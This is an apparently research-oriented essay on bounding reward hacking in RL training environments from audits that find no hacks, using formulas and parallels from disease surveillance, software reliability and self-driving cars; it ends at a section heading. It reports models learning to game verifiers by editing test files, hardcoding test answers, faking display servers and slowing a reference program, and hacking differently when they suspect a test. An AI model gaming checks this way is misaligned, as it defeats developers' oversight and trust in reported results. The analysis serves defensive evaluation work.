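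Submissions from models that are simply trying to pass give the objection better support. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Rajan's attacks succeeded in 9 of 112 tasks (8%). Among 1,344 passing patches by the five highest-scoring models with downloadable patches, Rajan confirmed 12 as wrong (0.9%). In a public set of training episodes that had earned the reward, 9 of 384 contained a wrong fix. These are all minimum counts, and a share of tasks is not directly comparable with a share of patches, but they suggest that ordinary models use far fewer exploits than a determined attacker can find.

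This is a good reason not to use an attacker's success rate to forecast what will happen in training, but a much weaker reason to doubt a clean audit. If an attacker with the reference solution, the tests and an instruction to cheat finds nothing, a policy without that help would probably find nothing either in the same number of attempts. An auditor can report both bounds, using the ordinary policy's to estimate current behaviour and the assisted attacker's as a more cautious figure.

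A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* describes tests of four models on a sorting task, with various kinds of pressure and some versions that were impossible to solve. Claude Opus 4 sometimes mentioned in its reasoning whether it was in an evaluation or in real use, and the experimenters compared its hack rates in the two cases. If suspicion makes a model more careful, an audit that looks like a test will give a bound that is too low. Planted folders and instructions to cheat are both likely to make a model suspicious. The auditor should therefore run part of the audit with exactly the prompts, tools and environments that training will use, so that the model cannot tell that part from training.

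## From a rate per episode to a share of hackable environments

The bounds so far are on how often a policy hacks, but a curator decides whether to buy, repair or discard whole environments. For those decisions, the hackable share, the fraction of environments with at least one exploit, is often more useful. An audit that finds no hacks can bound this share too, but only if the auditor makes an assumption about how often the policy would use an exploit where one exists.

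### Why curators ask for the share

The exploit rate can change sharply during training while the environments stay the same. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), small language models learned from about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed reward hacking. Their hack rates were close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but within 100 steps they had learned to exploit the reward, and two of them reached peak hack rates of 80–90%. An audit at the start of reinforcement learning would have found few hacks or none, although the environments were already exploitable.

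A hackable environment doesn't always lead to hacking. Without the 15,600 examples, only two of the eight models learned to exploit the reward. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the same starting policy can hack at very different rates under different training recipes. A curator who doesn't yet know which model or training recipe will be used therefore has good reason to ask how many environments are defective.

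### The formula

Suppose that in every hackable environment the policy hacks in at least a fraction f of its episodes. Then k episodes in such an environment include at least one hack with probability at least

d = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

This d is the audit's sensitivity to a hackable environment. A randomly drawn environment is hackable with probability h, so it produces a hack with probability at least hd. The chance that m environments all come up clean is then at most (1 − hd)ᵐ. Setting this to 5% and solving for h gives the bound

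h ≤ (1 − 0.05^(1/m)) / d ≈ 3/(md)

*Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) gives the same two steps for animal diseases, with herds in place of environments and animals in place of episodes.

The hypothetical audit covers 500 environments, with 20 episodes in each. If f is 1%, d is 18% and the upper bound on the share of hackable environments is 3.3%, or about 660 of the 20,000 environments. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, those 660 environments would have cost between $130,000 and $1.3 million.

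| Assumed hack rate in a hackable environment (f) | Chance that 20 episodes reveal it (d) | 95% bound on the hackable share | Environments out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.60% | 120 |
| 5% | 64% | 0.93% | 190 |
| 1% | 18% | 3.3% | 660 |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 30% | 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | none | all |

In the last row the formula returns about 300%, so the audit puts no limit on the share. Even if every environment were hackable at that rate, the audit would find no hacks 37% of the time.

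Each environment counts only once, so the auditor needs no further correction for clustering within environments. If the monitor misses some hacks independently of one another, the auditor multiplies f by the monitor's sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 60%, the 3.3% becomes 5.3%.

### An assumption the clean data cannot supply

The chance of a clean audit depends on h and d only through their product. The invented audit limits hd to 0.6%, which fits a pool where 0.6% of environments are hackable and the policy always hacks them, but fits equally well with a pool where 30% are hackable and 20 episodes reveal only one in fifty of those. More clean episodes lower the limit on hd but don't determine h and d separately.

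Veterinarians make the same kind of assumption openly when they pick a design prevalence. According to the documentation of epiR, a statistics package for epidemiologists, this is a fixed value unrelated to the actual prevalence. A survey of herds needs two such values, one for the share of infected herds and one for the share of infected animals within an infected herd. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* uses 5% and 30%, which led to a sample of 62 herds with nine animals from each. If only 3% of the animals in an infected herd carried the virus, finding no infection in this sample would rule out only shares of infected herds above about 20%.

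For a contagious disease, there is reason to expect a high share of infected animals within an affected herd, since one infected animal infects others. Kopacka notes in *FFD*, the manual for another package of this kind, that planners usually take this share from expert opinion or earlier surveys. Exploits don't spread from one episode to the next if every episode starts from a fresh copy of the environment. The policy may think of an exploit in every episode or in one in a million.

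Some real exploits are used very rarely. KernelBench is a benchmark that scores programs for graphics processors by their speedup over a reference program. Zhong and colleagues found that an attacker could locate the reference program in memory and slow it down, which produced a reported speedup of more than 93,000 times. Attackers that could read the verifier used this exploit twice during the hardening runs. A stronger model that could not read the verifier never used it in 49 attempts on the same task. By the exact formula, that model's rate for the exploit could be as high as 5.9%.

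Known hackable environments give a biased estimate of f, because an auditor learns that an environment is hackable by seeing a hack in it. Suppose the policy hacks half of a pool's hackable environments in 50% of episodes and the other half in 1%. An audit with 20 episodes per environment would find nearly all of the first group and 18% of the second. About 85% of the hackable environments it found would then have the high rate, compared with 50% in the pool. The 58% hack rate in Terminal Wrench has this bias, since a task had to be hacked to be included.

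Repairing environments makes a high f harder to defend. Zhong and colleagues found that many hackable tasks have several separate exploits. In one task, the model has to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Attackers passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process that looked like the display server, or by replacing the program that lists resolutions with a script that prints the expected text. If a developer blocks only the most popular exploit, the environment is still hackable, but the policy hacks it less often. An f taken from the original environments would be too high for the repaired ones, and the resulting bound would be too low.

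The auditor can avoid the assumption by including f in the claim. The invented audit supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that at most 3.3% of the environments have a per-episode hack rate of 1% or more, whatever the rates in the others. The auditor needs the assumption only to shorten this to "at most 3.3% of the environments are hackable".

### Spreading a fixed budget

For a fixed number of episodes, the auditor gets the lowest bound on the share by using as many environments as possible. Each further episode in an environment adds less to d than the one before, because it matters only if all the earlier ones were clean. Doubling k therefore less than doubles d, while doubling m doubles the product md in the formula. The table shows the bounds from 10,000 clean episodes:

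| Environments | Episodes in each | Bound if f = 50% | Bound if f = 5% | Bound if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.06% | 0.60% | 3.0% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.15% | 0.66% | 3.1% |
| 500 | 20 | 0.60% | 0.93% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.7% |

Spreading the episodes across environments never makes the bound worse, but it helps much more with exploits that the policy uses often. When f is 1%, 20 episodes in one environment are nearly as useful as 20 in different ones, because the single environment rarely produces a second, redundant hack.

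Ecologists face a similar choice when they estimate the fraction of sites that a species occupies. In *Designing occupancy studies*, MacKenzie and Royle (2005) recommend visiting more sites less intensively when the species is rare, but they still advise at least three visits per site under a standard design, even when a single visit detects the species more than half the time. Ecologists use the pattern of sightings and misses across visits to estimate how often they overlook the species. An auditor who finds no hacks has no such pattern, so repeated episodes can't show how often the audit overlooks a hackable environment.

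The advice changes if setting up an environment is expensive, for example because someone has to build its container and read its verifier. If setup costs as much as C episodes, the cost of reaching a given bound is proportional to (C + k)/d. With C = 10 and f = 1%, the cheapest design runs about 42 episodes per environment. Running 20 costs 9% more, and running one costs about seven times as much. Kopacka's manual works through the same trade-off for Austrian sheep, with a cost of 30 per herd and 7 per animal. The cheapest plan there tests up to five animals in each of 1,830 herds.

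An auditor may also need fewer episodes if they concentrate on the environments most likely to be hackable. In an epiR example, dairy herds have five times the disease risk of beef herds, and mixed herds have three times the risk of beef herds. A survey weighted towards the riskier herds needs 147 herds, whereas a random one would need about 314. The saving depends on the assumed risks being right. For terminal tasks, Bercovich and colleagues found hackable shares between 12.9% and 24.0% in the five collections they examined, so knowing which collection a task came from would have helped only a little.

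### Clearing one environment, or testing all of them

The curator can't tell from a low hackable share which environments are sound. To rule out a hack rate of f in a particular environment, the auditor needs about 3/f clean episodes there. For an f of 1%, running the required 299 episodes in each of the 20,000 environments would take about 6 million episodes, three times as many as the planned training run.

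Twenty clean episodes are weak evidence that an environment isn't hackable. Suppose that 17% of a vendor's environments are hackable and that f is 1%. A particular environment then has a 17% chance of being hackable before the audit and, by Bayes' rule, still has a 14% chance after 20 clean episodes. If f were 5%, the chance would fall to about 7%. The curator therefore can't certify the 500 audited environments and treat only the other 19,500 as at risk.

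Testing every environment removes the risk of leaving hackable ones out of the sample, but the policy may still not hack during the episodes it runs in them. If D environments are hackable, the chance of seeing no hacks in any of them is at most (1 − d)ᴰ. With 20 episodes per environment and an f of 1%, this is 0.818ᴰ, which is 6.0% for 14 environments and 4.9% for 15. If an audit of the whole pool finds no hacks, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that at most 14 environments, or 0.07%, are hackable.

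This bound doesn't depend on the size of the pool. If twenty episodes in every environment are all clean, the upper bound is 14 hackable environments whether the pool has 2,000 or 200,000, although the larger audit needs 100 times as many episodes. Auditing the developer's pool this way would take 400,000 episodes, a fifth of the training run. Running one episode in each environment would take only 20,000, but if all were clean, the upper bound would be about 300 hackable environments.

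Most of the improvement from 660 to 14 comes from running 40 times as many episodes. The separate benefit of covering every environment is clearest when detection is perfect, meaning that the policy always hacks where it can. In that case, finding no hacks in a sample of 500 environments would still allow for up to about 120 hackable ones, while finding no hacks in all 20,000 would mean that none are hackable.

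Even with full coverage, the limit depends on f. It rises from 14 environments to about 150 when f is 0.1%, and to about 1,500 when f is 0.01%. An exploit that the probing policy never uses can remain in any number of environments.

### What repeated attacks find

A single pass over every environment can miss hackable tasks, even when repeated passes find similar numbers of them. In Rajan's audit, the three runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks out of 49. Together they found 35, so each run missed six or seven.

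Rajan reports that 29 tasks were hackable in at least two runs. Together with the other published counts, this means that 21 were hackable in all three runs, eight in exactly two and six in only one. On average, a run found 81% of these 35 tasks, which is an upper limit on its sensitivity because all three runs may have missed other hackable tasks.

If every hackable task were equally likely to be found in each run, about 18 tasks should have turned up in all three runs, 13 in two and 3 in one. More tasks than that turned up in all three runs and in only one. With so few tasks this could be chance, but we would expect it if the attacker hacks some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally. MacKenzie and Royle warn that when detection varies between sites, models that ignore the variation underestimate occupancy. The true number of hackable tasks is therefore probably above 35.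 Rajan recommends that auditors name the attacker and report repeated runs.

In the larger audit behind Terminal Wrench, Bercovich and colleagues had models make more than 40,000 attempts on 1,860 tasks, or about 21 per task, close to the 20 in the invented audit. They found 395 candidate hackable tasks, and further attacks and checks confirmed 331 of them. The 331 is best read as a minimum, because if models used a task's exploit in only 1% of attempts, 21 attempts would miss it about four times out of five.

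Zhong and colleagues describe the same audit and report that 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) were hackable. A language model classified which passing attempts were hacks, and the researchers checked its classifications by hand in the first 49 environments and found no false positives. If those 49 were typical, the exact formula for a count of zero gives an upper bound of 5.9% on the error rate, or about 19 of the 323 tasks.

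The 16% is also calculated inconsistently, because the total of 1,968 counts 108 tasks twice where the collections overlap, while the 323 hackable tasks exclude duplicates. Dividing 323 by the 1,860 distinct tasks gives 17.4%.

### Stating the unit

The invented audit supports a simple upper bound of 0.03% on the exploit rate per episode. Up to 120 of the 20,000 environments could still be hackable if the policy always hacks wherever it can, and up to 660 if it hacks in 1% of episodes in hackable environments. Applying the 0.03% bound directly to environments would wrongly limit the number to six.

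Audits that find hacks have the same problem. Before Zhong and colleagues hardened 77 terminal tasks, 39.2% of a model's attempts to cheat passed the verifier, and at least one of three attempts passed on 55.8% of tasks. Hardening cut these figures to 16.7% and 30.3%. A vendor could advertise the same work as a 57% reduction in successful attacks or a 46% reduction in hackable tasks. Converting one percentage into the other requires knowing how successes cluster across tasks. If successes had been independent and equally likely on every task, at least one of three attempts would have passed on 78% of the original tasks, rather than 55.8%.

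A European plan for testing deer, described in *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids*, gives a separate limit for each unit. It calls for 3,000 animals, 30 from each of up to 100 sampling units. The planners equate this with a design prevalence of 0.1% for the whole population, 3% for the sampling units and 10% for the animals within one unit. An auditor can set out a clean result in the same way, and should add the policy and the assumed hack rate. For the invented audit, the statement could read:

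> The auditor drew 500 of the pool's 20,000 environments at random and ran [model and version], with [prompt and tools], for 20 episodes in each. Reviewers confirmed no reward hacks. With 95% confidence, at most 3.3% of the pool's environments, or about 660, have a hack rate of 1% or more per episode under this policy. For a hack rate of 0.1% or more, the limit is 30% of environments. The audit sets no limit on the share of environments with exploits that this policy uses less than once in 10,000 episodes.

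The auditor can give limits for several thresholds without correcting for multiple comparisons, because if any one of these limits were false, an audit like this would have had at most a 5% chance of finding no hacks. Choosing the most flattering threshold after the audit is therefore statistically valid, but it can mislead. A reader who sees only the 0.6% limit for environments that the policy always hacks won't learn that the limit is fifty times higher at a threshold of 0.1%.

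The statement should also make clear what could still be wrong with the pool. *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, a study of the sheep disease scrapie, explains that with a 10% design prevalence, up to 10% of the population could still be infected even if no cases turn up. Similarly, the developer should state that up to 660 unidentified environments could still reward cheating in at least one episode in a hundred.

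## From a clean audit to a full training run

In the invented case, the training run is 200 times as long as the audit, so hacks too rare to appear in 10,000 episodes may well appear in 2 million. Training also reinforces any hack that earns a reward, so the exploit rate may rise during the run. This effect is much harder to predict than the effect of the extra episodes, which an auditor can calculate.

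### Two hundred times as many episodes

Suppose for now that the exploit rate stays constant during training. A rate of 0.03%, the audit's simple upper bound, would produce 600 hacks in 2 million episodes. A rate of 0.6%, the assumption-free bound, would produce 12,000. For the run to have a 95% chance of no hacks, the rate would have to be below about 1 in 39 million. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 117 million clean episodes.

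For a given exploit rate p, the chance that m further episodes are all clean is (1 − p)ᵐ. An auditor who has chosen a prior can calculate the chance of a clean run directly by averaging this over the posterior for p.

For a beta prior with first parameter a, the average has a simple approximation. Before any testing, the chance that N episodes are all clean depends mostly on how much prior weight lies on rates below about 1/N, since higher rates would probably have produced a hack. Near zero, the weight below a rate x is proportional to xᵃ, so the chance is proportional to 1/Nᵃ. To get the chance of m more clean episodes after n clean ones, the auditor divides the chance for all n + m episodes by the chance for the first n:

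P(m more clean, given n clean) ≈ (n / (n + m))ᵃ

The table applies this to the invented case. The log-uniform prior is not a beta prior, so its row comes from integrating over the posterior.

| Prior | Chance that 2 million episodes are clean after 10,000 clean ones | Clean episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1) | 0.5% | 38 million |
| Jeffreys (a = 0.5) | 7% | 18.5 million |
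| Log-uniform, 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹ | 39% | 33 million |

The log-uniform figure of 39% again depends on the lower limit of the prior. It falls to 1.2% with a limit of 10⁻⁶ and rises to 70% with a limit of 10⁻¹². But under all three priors in the table, a developer who wants a 95% chance of a clean run needs an audit 9 to 19 times as long as the run.

These figures treat episodes as independent. If the policy always hacks in some environments and never in the others, the auditor should count environments instead of episodes. With a uniform prior on the hackable share, the chance that none of the other 19,500 environments is hackable after 500 clean ones is 501/20,001, or 2.5%. This is higher than the 0.5% for independent episodes because concentrating the same number of hacks in fewer environments makes a pool more likely to have none. But the developer should also expect more hacks, about 3,900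 across about 39 environments, compared with about 200 if episodes were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same result for software testing in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a system survives a further period t after a period t₀ without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is the formula above with a = 1. After a thousand hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another thousand. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, and an even chance of surviving that long would take a billion failure-free hours of testing. In the invented case, 10,000 clean episodes give an even chance that the next 10,000, the first 0.5% of the training run, are also clean.

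Strong prior beliefs can raise these odds, but then the odds come mostly from the beliefs rather than the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but is willing to test for only a thousand. The tester essentially has to believe the system has that chance before testing starts.

Repairing faults as they appear helps less and less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers tried to fix the cause of every failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the system's mean time to failure at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures surface first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. An auditor who repairs exploits as they appear should expect the same pattern, with the rarest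 exploits surfacing only during the training run.

### Why training can raise the rate

The software in these calculations does not change after the test, but a model in training does. A simple mathematical model shows how large the change could be.

Suppose that a hack earns 1 unit of reward more than any other episode. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, equal to a weight β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p is the hack rate before training and q the rate afterwards, training tries to maximise

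q − β × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The first term is the extra reward from hacking, and the bracket is the smallest divergence that a change from p to q requires. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/β

The best policy's odds of hacking are therefore e^(1/β) times the original odds. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises a hack rate of 0.03% to 87%.

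| Penalty weight (β) | Factor on the odds | Final rate from 0.03% | Final rate from 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.08% | 0.000003% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 4.3% | 0.00015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 87% | 0.02% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.9% | 83% |

To keep the final rate below 1% with β = 0.1, the developer would need a starting rate below about 1 in 2.2 million. An audit would need 6.5 million clean episodes to show this at 95% confidence.

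Penalties in practice can be much weaker. The reward-hacking experiments in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a penalty weight of 0.001 in one environment and no penalty in the other. With weights like these, the formula predicts near-certain hacking from any starting rate that an audit could measure. Yet many training runs never reach that level of hacking, so the formula must leave out something important.

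Training can only reinforce episodes that the policy produces. If the policy hacks once in 100 million episodes, a run of 2 million has only a 2% chance of containing a hack. Even a hack that occurs may spread slowly at first, because a rare event contributes little to each update. If training adjusts a single hack-or-not choice by gradient ascent, the time until the policy usually hacks is roughly inversely proportional to the starting rate. Under this simple model, a low exploit rate protects a short run much better than a long one.

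The formula also assumes that honest work earns less than hacking, but a verifier normally gives a correct solution the same reward as a hack. The optimum then multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged. The hack rate therefore rises most in environments that the model can pass only by cheating. With β = 0.1 and a starting hack rate of 0.03%, the final hack rate is 87% if the model never solves the task honestly, 2.9% if it does so 1% of the time, and 0.06% if it does so half the time.

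GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, creates a similar difference between tasks. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Li and colleagues calculate how strongly it reinforces a hack in a group of 16 attempts. The hack's weight in the update is 3.75 if no other attempt passes, about 0.97 if seven others pass, and zero if all 16 pass.

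Hacking can grow only in environments that have an exploit. The 87% figure for the whole pool assumes that every environment has an exploit that the policy uses in 0.03% of episodes. The same average could come from a pool where 3% of environments are hackable and the policy hacks those in 1% of episodes. Training with β = 0.1 could then push the rate in those environments above 99%, but the rate for the pool could not exceed 3%. The share of hackable environments, rather than the exploit rate measured before training, therefore caps how far training can raise the pool's exploit rate.

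### Hacking from a near-zero start

The experiments in *Countdown-Code* come closest to the developer's situation, because hacking was almost absent when reinforcement learning began. The model has to write an arithmetic expression that uses given numbers to reach a target. It can edit the problem file and the test file, so it can cheat by changing the target or by making the test always pass. The researchers compute the true answer separately, so they can count hacks exactly.

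Several models learned to hack during reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on the slightly contaminated examples described earlier. One, Qwen2.5-7B, hacked in over 96% of episodes in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the hacking examples, of which there were fewer than 200, and repeated the procedure with the same model, hacking stayed near zero throughout and the model solved about 78% of the problems legitimately.

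Both versions of the model thus began reinforcement learning with little or no visible hacking. A small audit at that point could easily have found no hacks in either, though one would soon hack almost constantly. They differed in their earlier training data, which an auditor who only counts hacks would never examine.

A near-zero exploit rate does not always grow, even in an environment that is easy to exploit. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning on contaminated examples, and two smaller models remained below 20%. Without the fine-tuning, six models never learned to hack and got better at the task instead.

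The researchers also varied the share of hacks among 2,000 fine-tuning examples. In all three models they tested, hacking started later with a 5% share than with 10% or 20%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the lower share only delayed hacking, as the hack rate eventually reached about 80% with all three shares. In Qwen2.5-3B, hacking levelled off at about 19% of episodes with the 5% share and at roughly half with the other two.

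Hacking also spread to tasks outside the training set. Before any of the training, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 3% of its solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Afterwards, it cheated in 38%. It had learned to override the test file in one environment, but on HumanEval it hardcoded answers to the visible tests. In the invented pool, a few defective environments could therefore raise the hack rate in others whose exploits the policy had not previously used.

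### Once hacks are common

Other experiments begin with far more hacking than is consistent with a clean audit, so they are better evidence about what happens after hacking is established. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward.

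Before reinforcement learning, the model gave correct answers 30.5% of the time and hacks 39.1% of the time. After 20 rounds of GRPO, with 320 sampled answers in total, it gave correct answers 2.2% of the time and hacks 97.2% of the time. The verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, which a developer watching only the reward would have taken for success.

Correct answers and hacks earned the same reward in this experiment, so the idealised formula predicted that the ratio between them would stay at about 39 to 30. It changed because updating a neural network to make one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others, and copying a hint carries over easily from one prompt to the next. Equal rewards therefore protect less against hacking than the formula suggests.

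Moya and colleagues derive a condition, based on the sum of two effects, under which hacks become more likely relative to correct answers. "Hack bias" always favours hacks and grows with their share of accepted answers. "Leakage" can favour either hacks or correct answers, depending on whether the changes that make correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones also make hacks more likely relative to correct ones.

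They tested the condition in simulated problems with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each, starting with two thirds of responses accepted. When hacks made up half of the accepted responses, correctness fell throughout training. When hacks made up 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, and when they made up 10%, it kept rising. In this setup, the condition gives a break-even share of 25% at the start of training.

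That number doesn't hold in general. When Moya and colleagues changed only the features of the rejected responses, leakage changed too. In one version the break-even share is 75%, and in another hacks become more common at first, however rare they are. A clean audit can't show which case applies, because it contains no hacks to compare with the correct answers.

Li and colleagues started from models that hacked in about a quarter of episodes. In one environment, Qwen3-4B wrote solutions to programming problems and could define its own test function, which the grader would then run. Without intervention, its hack rate rose to 53.4% by the last ten of 40 training steps.

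They then checked a third of the passing answers against the problems' real tests, starting with the problems where the fewest attempts had passed, and gave each hack they caught a much lower reward than an ordinary failure. Hacking fell to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they checked groups in random order instead, with the same penalty and budget rule, hacking stayed between 36% and 52%.

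A low hack rate during training can be temporary. In one run, Li and colleagues checked only a tenth of the passing answers and used a heavier penalty. Hacking fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20 but was back up to 10.2% by the last five steps. When they continued the run, it reached 44.9% within ten steps. A developer who measured the rate only at its lowest point would have badly underestimated how much the model would hack later.

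### Forecasting when hacking takes over

A developer cannot reliably rank training plans by auditing the initial policy, because the starting hack rate does not determine the outcome. *SimHack* tested this relationship in 325 training runs on programming problems and recorded the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts were hacks. Some policies with a higher initial hack rate took longer to reach that point than policies with a lower one.

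The training plan strongly affected when hacking took over. More attempts per problem could bring the takeover forward, probably because rare hacks then turn up sooner. Presenting easy problems first also tended to bring it forward. The researchers suggest that this leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct answers compete with the hacks. The curricula they chose to delay hacking reached the halfway mark 96.6% later, on average, than four ordinary ones.

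The forecasting tool tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack, and any other outcome for each problem. It uses a few reference runs to estimate how each sampled outcome changes these probabilities, then simulates a new plan many times. Using ten reference runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median takeover step for a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%. Estimating the same median from five real runs of the larger model gave an error of 23.5%.

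The simulator's forecasts are impressive but of limited use after a clean audit. To learn how hacking spreads, the simulator needs reference runs that come from the same environment and contain hacks. It also works with logarithms of probabilities, so the researchers replace an initial estimate of zero with a small positive number. A developer who had seen no hacks would start the forecast from that arbitrary number.

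Li and colleagues' simpler forecast has the same limit. At the starting checkpoint, they measured whether the next update would on balance make hacks more or less likely. The direction of this effect correctly predicted whether hacking would be suppressed in 33 of 39 runs. But if the sample contains no hacks, the measured effect is exactly zero and can't be used to predict either outcome.

A developer can instead keep checking during the run, since training produces 2 million episodes anyway. Moya and colleagues prove that no method relying only on prompts, answers and rewards can detect hacks in general, because these would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. The developer therefore needs an independent check of correctness, but it can cover only some of the answers. In the digit task, checking a quarter of accepted answers and correcting the updates accordingly took about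 72 checks per run, and the model finished with 95.2% correct answers.

### Learning from episodes without a hack

So far, each clean episode has counted only as zero hacks. An auditor can learn more from a language model's own probabilities by calculating how likely the model was to produce a particular hack that it did not produce. Twenty episodes would normally all be clean whether that probability was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 billion, but the risk over a long training run would be very different.

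Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting method on this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it leads to a given behaviour. For one specific output, they can calculate this in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities of the output's tokens. For a behaviour that can take many forms, they have to sample many outputs and count how many show the behaviour.

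Most of the risk usually comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, so the method looks only at those. It converts each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is roughly linear in ψ when ψ is large. The forecaster fits a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extends it to a larger number of queries.

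The line means that −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is typically 1 in a million among 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of its earlier value. The same factor gives 6.1 for 10,000 queries and 4.1 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. The evaluation would probably have contained no instance of the behaviour, yet the riskiest of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce it about once in 60 attempts.

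Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the highest probability in a set of queries were within a factor of ten 72% of the time across the sizes and models they tried, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

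They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each query once, which is close to what a developer wants to know about a training run. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were typically off by a factor of about 20. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-hundred chance, but not to support a 95% bound.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the method. A forecast based on ten values varies from sample to sample, and a small evaluation may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation, and they tested the method only on query sets up to about a thousand times larger than the evaluation.

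They did not apply the method to reward hacks. Their other tests used multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as whether a model would resist being switched off. Going from 500 audited environments to a pool of 20,000 is a factor of 40, well within the range they tested, but reward hacks raise other difficulties.

An auditor can calculate a hack's probability without sampling only if they know what the hack looks like, so this method can't cover exploits that nobody has thought of. For a known exploit, such as the patch that special-cases the name "bar", they can compute how likely the model is to write it. But the model could write the same exploit in thousands of slightly different ways, so the probability of any one version understates the total. Sampling and counting would include all the versions, but if the hack is rare, the auditor would probably count zero again.

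The straight line may also fail for a pool of environments. If one in a thousand has a badly broken verifier, a sample of 500 will probably contain none. The ten highest scores would then come from sound or nearly sound environments, and extending a line fitted to those scores would not reveal the broken ones.

Training also changes the policy, so a forecast made beforehand describes only the starting model. For known exploits, the developer can recompute the probabilities at each checkpoint. Jones and colleagues propose monitoring released models in a similar way. Suppose the probability of a known hack rises from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million between two checkpoints. The developer would see the hundredfold increase, while a new audit of 10,000 episodes would still have a 99% chance of finding nothing.

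## The parallel with failure-free miles in autonomous vehicles

Makers of self-driving cars faced the developer's problem earlier. They also want to make claims about a very large amount of use from a much smaller test, in which the worst kind of failure may never occur. One company's cars have now driven enough miles without human drivers to show which claims such a record can support.

### How many miles would be enough

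In 2016, Google had 55 self-driving cars, which had covered about 1.3 million miles. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was human driving in the United States in 2013, which resulted in 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
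|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (no events in the test) | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

The figures differ because the claims require different numbers of events. The first row uses the planning formula for a count of zero, so the test must be long enough that cars with the human death rate would cause three deaths on average. Estimating a rate within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count x is about 1.96/√x, and (1.96/0.2)² is 96. That is 32 times as many deaths, so it takes 32 times as many miles. Injuries are about 71 times as common as deaths, so each figure for injuries is about 71 times smaller.

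The 275 million miles are a minimum. Cars that were 20% safer than human drivers would have a 9% chance of covering that distance without a death. Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The fleet would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and 400 years to drive 8.8 billion. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them.

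Engineers had made the same argument about aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that statistical testing of such software would take far too long. They found that modeling how reliability improves as developers fix faults does not avoid this problem. Running several separately written programs side by side does not avoid it either, because tests cannot establish that the programs fail independently at the very low rates required. Littlewood and Strigini published their similar result the same year.

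Cars require much less failure-free testing than aircraft. To show that an aircraft has a rate below one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, engineers would need 3 billion failure-free hours. The 275 million failure-free miles required for cars take 11 million hours at 25 miles per hour, about 1/270 as many.

### What 271 million miles have settled

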